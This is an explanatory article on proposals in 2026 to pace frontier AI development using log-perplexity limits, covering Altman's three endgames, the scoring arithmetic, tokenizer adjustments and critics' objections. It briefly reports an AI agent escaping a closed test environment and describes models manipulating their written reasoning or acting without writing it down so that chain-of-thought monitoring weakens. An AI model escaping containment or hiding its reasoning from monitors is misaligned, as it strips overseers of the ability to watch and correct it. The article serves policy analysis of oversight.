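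Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, and wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce those standards. On 12 September Dario Amodei urged developers to slow down together in an essay titled "We must pace the frontier". He had measured the growth of training compute while at OpenAI in 2018 and now ran Anthropic.

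Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with rivals. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* added that an industry-wide agreement could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Neither of OpenAI's 2023 statements mentioned this obstacle. Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, though no rival had agreed to do the same.

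### The three proposals Altman described to staff

In July, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body able to slow development. Altman returned to the subject at a staff meeting in October, and two people who knew what he had said described his remarks to reporters. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the remarks, and Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of that story, gives more detail.

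Altman described three proposals that the industry had discussed:

- An international agency like the IAEA would inspect the most advanced developers.
- The leading laboratories would merge. Altman's label for this was the "Demis" plan, presumably after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
- One company would get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else, or, in The Information's headline, melt their GPUs (the chips used for AI). This was the "Eliezer" plan, after the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

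Altman preferred the agency and rejected the idea of a single dominant company. He hoped to settle on a direction within a year. He told staff that, until then, OpenAI could not risk falling behind.

None of the three proposals, as reported, limits the growth of compute. The agency would let developers continue their research and step in once a model reached a fixed level of capability. Laboratories merged into a joint project could go as fast as they liked, and a dominant company would halt its rivals but might not slow down itself. OpenAI's May 2023 statement included both the agency and the joint project. It also offered a yearly growth limit as the alternative to a joint project, but the 2026 proposals omit it.

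Altman had also complained to staff that the industry had produced too few workable ideas for slowing down. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic planned to launch a standards body around the end of the year, but according to Huxiu they were still arguing over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

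### How log-perplexity works

Pacing AI requires a way to measure its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity for this. He regards training a language model as building a very good predictor of text, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence this produces.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same thing as loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

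$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, which is the only probability that affects the score. If a model gives the last three words of the sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and the score is their average, 1.00. A better model might give the same words 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, for a score of 0.77.

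Those two results are close to the scores of GPT-3.5 and one of OpenAI's newest models, although OpenAI tests its models on a different kind of text, a part of its internal source code that it has kept out of their training. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main scores and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column below converts each score into the typical probability of the right token (strictly, the geometric mean, e^−L).

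| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
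| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.7 | about 50% | unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

OpenAI went from the first ChatGPT to new mathematics with a rise from 37% to 47%, which looks small for such a change. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki chose the range from 0.68 to 0.7 by extrapolating from recent progress. In that range, a model typically gives the right token an even chance, but there is no known reason why that point should matter.

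### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. He wanted an industry standard to specify the first limit and the concrete conditions developers would have to meet before crossing it. Further limits would follow in the same way. The full passage is in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a LessWrong post from the same day. Separately, Pachocki asked developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68 to 0.7 range, on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the safety arguments for them.

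His example of a sufficient achievement was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which OpenAI reads the reasoning that a model writes out and looks for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI avoids training the model on how this reasoning looks, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. In September Pachocki had said that this monitoring was becoming less reliable because models' reasoning was mixing with messages that OpenAI does have to supervise, models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they could do more without writing anything down.

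He also worried about timing. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to a model scoring about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thought something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring work would struggle to keep up.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, pointed out that Pachocki had not said where the first limit should be or when it should begin. Pachocki gave 0.68 to 0.7 as a forecast of where new abilities would appear, not as the limit. Altman endorsed the post and hoped the field would agree on common limits.

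### What a yearly limit on the score would have meant

OpenAI published scores for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

In May 2023, OpenAI suggested limiting progress to a fixed amount per year. To apply that kind of limit to these numbers, suppose developers had agreed to let the best score fall by no more than 0.022 a year.

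| Improvement in log-perplexity | Time under the limit | Time at the pace since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (GPT-4) to 0.80 | 5.0 years | 8.5 months |
| 0.80 to 0.76 | 1.8 years | 3 months |
| 0.76 to 0.70 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 11 months | 1.5 months |

If the limit had started from GPT-4 in March 2023, the ceiling in November 2026 would have been about 0.83. Developers would have had to wait until March 2028 for a model scoring 0.80, and until about the start of 2030 for one scoring 0.76. These figures assume developers could save up unused progress. If each year's unused allowance had expired, the wait would have been longer, because OpenAI's scores barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4.

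The same limit would have been hard to apply to single models. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which is more than the limit would have allowed in three and a half years, and OpenAI made it in about a year at most. Such a limit would have forced developers to release models in much smaller steps or leave long gaps between them.

Nobody could have chosen 0.022 in 2023, because METR calculated it from later data. It may also be unusually low. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up its pre-training. Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used a compute overhang. gw offered this as the explanation that alternatives would have to improve on, not as an established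 fact.

If gw is right, OpenAI's scores show the end of an overhang, with little movement for years and then very rapid progress. The recent pace would then be partly a one-off, and the forecasts in the last column of the table would be too fast. An agreement that held back training runs and then collapsed could produce the same pattern.

There are doubts about the data as well. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test text was small. Broader capability indexes show no such break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation METR offered on 5 December, that models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens of output, which perplexity doesn't reflect. METR called this a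 hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research. The discrepancy would matter greatly to a regulator, because anyone relying on perplexity would have seen progress speed up sevenfold in early 2026 when capability indexes showed nothing unusual.

### Different tokenizers, different scores

Companies cannot compare their published scores directly because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim complained that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and that shorter tokens are easier to predict, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

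For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 760 (the sum of the negative logarithms). OpenAI's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and another company's splits it into 1,300. OpenAI's model then scores 0.76 per token and its rival scores 0.58, well past the range that worries Pachocki, although neither model is better.

Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is indeed simple. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* converts scores by counting tokens in a common way. If tokenizer A produces n_A tokens for a text and tokenizer B produces n_B, then model B's score on A's scale is

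$$L_{B\to A} = \frac{n_B}{n_A}\,L_B$$

In the example, this gives 1.3 × 0.58, or about 0.76. Davidmanheim's complaint was partly about manners, because he thought someone who wants a common rule in good faith should not leave competitors to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair to them.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz relayed a concern that the published scores might not correct for this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it generally needs fewer tokens for the same text, and each token is harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look slightly worse than they are, and METR's figure for the early years would be too low.

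Choosing a test text is harder than adjusting for tokenizers. OpenAI can't give competitors its private code to test on, and a model that has seen the text in training will predict it too well. A common limit would need a text that no developer had trained on, probably one that an outside body kept secret. Mowshowitz thought companies' scores didn't need to be comparable at first, because the trend within one company's models mattered most. That trend is enough for tracking progress, but a limit that everyone must obey requires comparable scores.

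### Progress that leaves the score unchanged

Perplexity measures a model after pre-training. Reinforcement learning can then make the model far more capable without changing its perplexity score. Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning does not lower perplexity.

A perplexity limit in force from 2023 to 2025 would have missed the main development of those years. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they appear to, the difference is about a year and a half of progress at the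 frontier's recent pace.

On 4 December, Anthropic replied to OpenAI with its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws, welcomed Pachocki's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica relays two of Anthropic's concerns. Developers held back in pre-training would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which brings its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then apply them all at once when the limit rose.

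Zach Stein-Perlman had made the second point more forcefully in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He thought an agreement had to slow AI research itself, because otherwise developers would keep accumulating better methods, and a country that stole them could end the agreement. He preferred caps on compute, followed by compulsory delays before deployment. OpenAI's February 2023 idea therefore still had supporters, although OpenAI no longer promoted it.

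Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for a second test that covers reasoning. But he did not say which measurements he meant, and any specific choice would have the same problems as time horizons and capability indexes.

### Prediction and danger

Andrew O'Shei raised a more basic objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026). He argued that a model's skill at predicting text, which perplexity measures, does not correspond neatly to its autonomy or its misuse of tools, and that perplexity cannot be used to predict what an agent will do "when handed an API key" (a password that lets software use an online service). He wanted developers to test whether agents complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments.

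A low score doesn't even guarantee right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a preprint that Cornelißen attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind, shows that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. High confidence in right answers can make up for mistakes. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it is always correct and scores 0.51. The second gives the right answer 0.95 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong but has a much better score, 0.14.

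Pachocki instead argues from experience that developers' models master benchmarks so quickly that the tests soon become useless, whereas OpenAI has used perplexity for years and found that models kept gaining new abilities as it fell. He doesn't claim to know which abilities will come next, and warns that there may be nobody testing for them today. This supports using a general measure, since a test for a specific danger only works if someone has thought of the danger. O'Shei's tests would be better at catching known problems, so it could be reasonable to require developers to pass both.

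Another weakness is that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor must be above zero. Pachocki noted that small improvements close to the floor might correspond to large jumps in ability. If the floor for OpenAI's test were 0.3, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error. If it were 0.6, the same move would remove more than a third. A yearly limit in fixed steps would therefore become looser as models approached the floor.

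### What perplexity adds to a compute limit

Despite these faults, a perplexity limit would cover gains from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on training compute leaves out. It would have covered Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher, for example. Pachocki considered it one advantage of the measure that such gains would count whether people or AI agents had found the better method. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was not sure perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from more efficient use of compute.

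OpenAI's data do not show how much of the recent fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka wanted to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would separate the two. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much a compute limit would have slowed the acceleration.

Loss is also easier to manage than other measures of capability. A developer can forecast it before a training run, check it during the run, and stop at the limit. Measuring a finished model's loss takes little time compared with the week or two METR needs to measure a time horizon. But an inspector would have to test the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which frontier companies rarely let outsiders use.

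Stein-Perlman thought a developer could easily cheat by making a model's perplexity worse while doing almost no harm to the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim accepted that a company could do this on purpose but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Keeping the test secret would make it harder to train for, but wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately making its model predict text badly, so inspectors would also have to look at how the company trained the model.

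Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. Mowshowitz, who listed most of the objections himself, still thought the measure highly useful and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. Kaplan's article gave Anthropic's scores twelve days after OpenAI's post.

### The two principles of 30 November

On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned Pachocki's suggestion into company policy. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that nobody should pass a threshold without showing that they have adequate safeguards.

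Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. They argued that shared rules were needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

Perplexity fits the second principle better than the first. OpenAI can tell whether a model has passed a certain score, but it can't tell from the score how the model compares with a person. Altman and Brockman left society to decide how far above human ability AI should be allowed to go.

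In May 2023, OpenAI argued against trying to prevent superintelligence. In 2026, it wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same.

### From a yearly rate to successive thresholds

| | 2023 statements | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | growth in compute for new models (February); growth in frontier capability (May) | level of capability, measured by perplexity "and other measurements" |
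| Number | none | none for the limit; 0.68 to 0.7 as the range where Pachocki expects new abilities |
| What starts the limit | "at some point" (February); no condition (May) | a first threshold that depends on whether people can still monitor models |
| What allows further growth | the passing of time | better monitoring and proof of safeguards |
| Who would check | nobody named (February); a new organisation (May) | nobody named |
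| Penalty | none | none |

The biggest change is in the condition for continued growth. The yearly rate limit proposed in 2023 would let growth continue automatically, whereas OpenAI's 2026 proposals would let developers pass the threshold only if monitoring improved enough. The 2026 version is potentially much stricter, because it could become a permanent halt if that never happened.

A halt brings back the difficulty OpenAI raised in 2023. The longer developers waited at a threshold, the more groups could secretly pass it. A ceiling that kept rising would lessen this problem.

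Between thresholds, however, the 2026 proposals would let a developer with good enough safeguards advance as fast as its chips allowed. The spacing of the thresholds would therefore determine how gradual progress was. Thresholds 0.08 apart would permit a jump as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Thresholds 0.02 apart would give inspectors more chances to intervene, but at the pace of 2026 a developer would reach a new one every six or seven weeks.

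The effect of a limit would also depend on who decided that monitoring had improved enough. A company could announce Pachocki's example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, without proving that it works. A company waiting at a threshold would be losing money every month, so it would have a strong reason to believe its own results. Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will know soon. Pachocki's September essay had proposed outside enforcement of safety standards, but in November neither he nor Altman and Brockman said who would judge the evidence for passing a limit.

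Kaplan understood Pachocki to mean that each laboratory could adopt the limits individually. Separate promises would be quicker to arrange than a treaty but easier to abandon. They might also raise fewer antitrust problems, though competitors can break the law even by coordinating informally. There was little time to arrange anything else. At the rate OpenAI's scores had fallen since February, a developer at 0.76 in late November would reach 0.70 in about April 2027.
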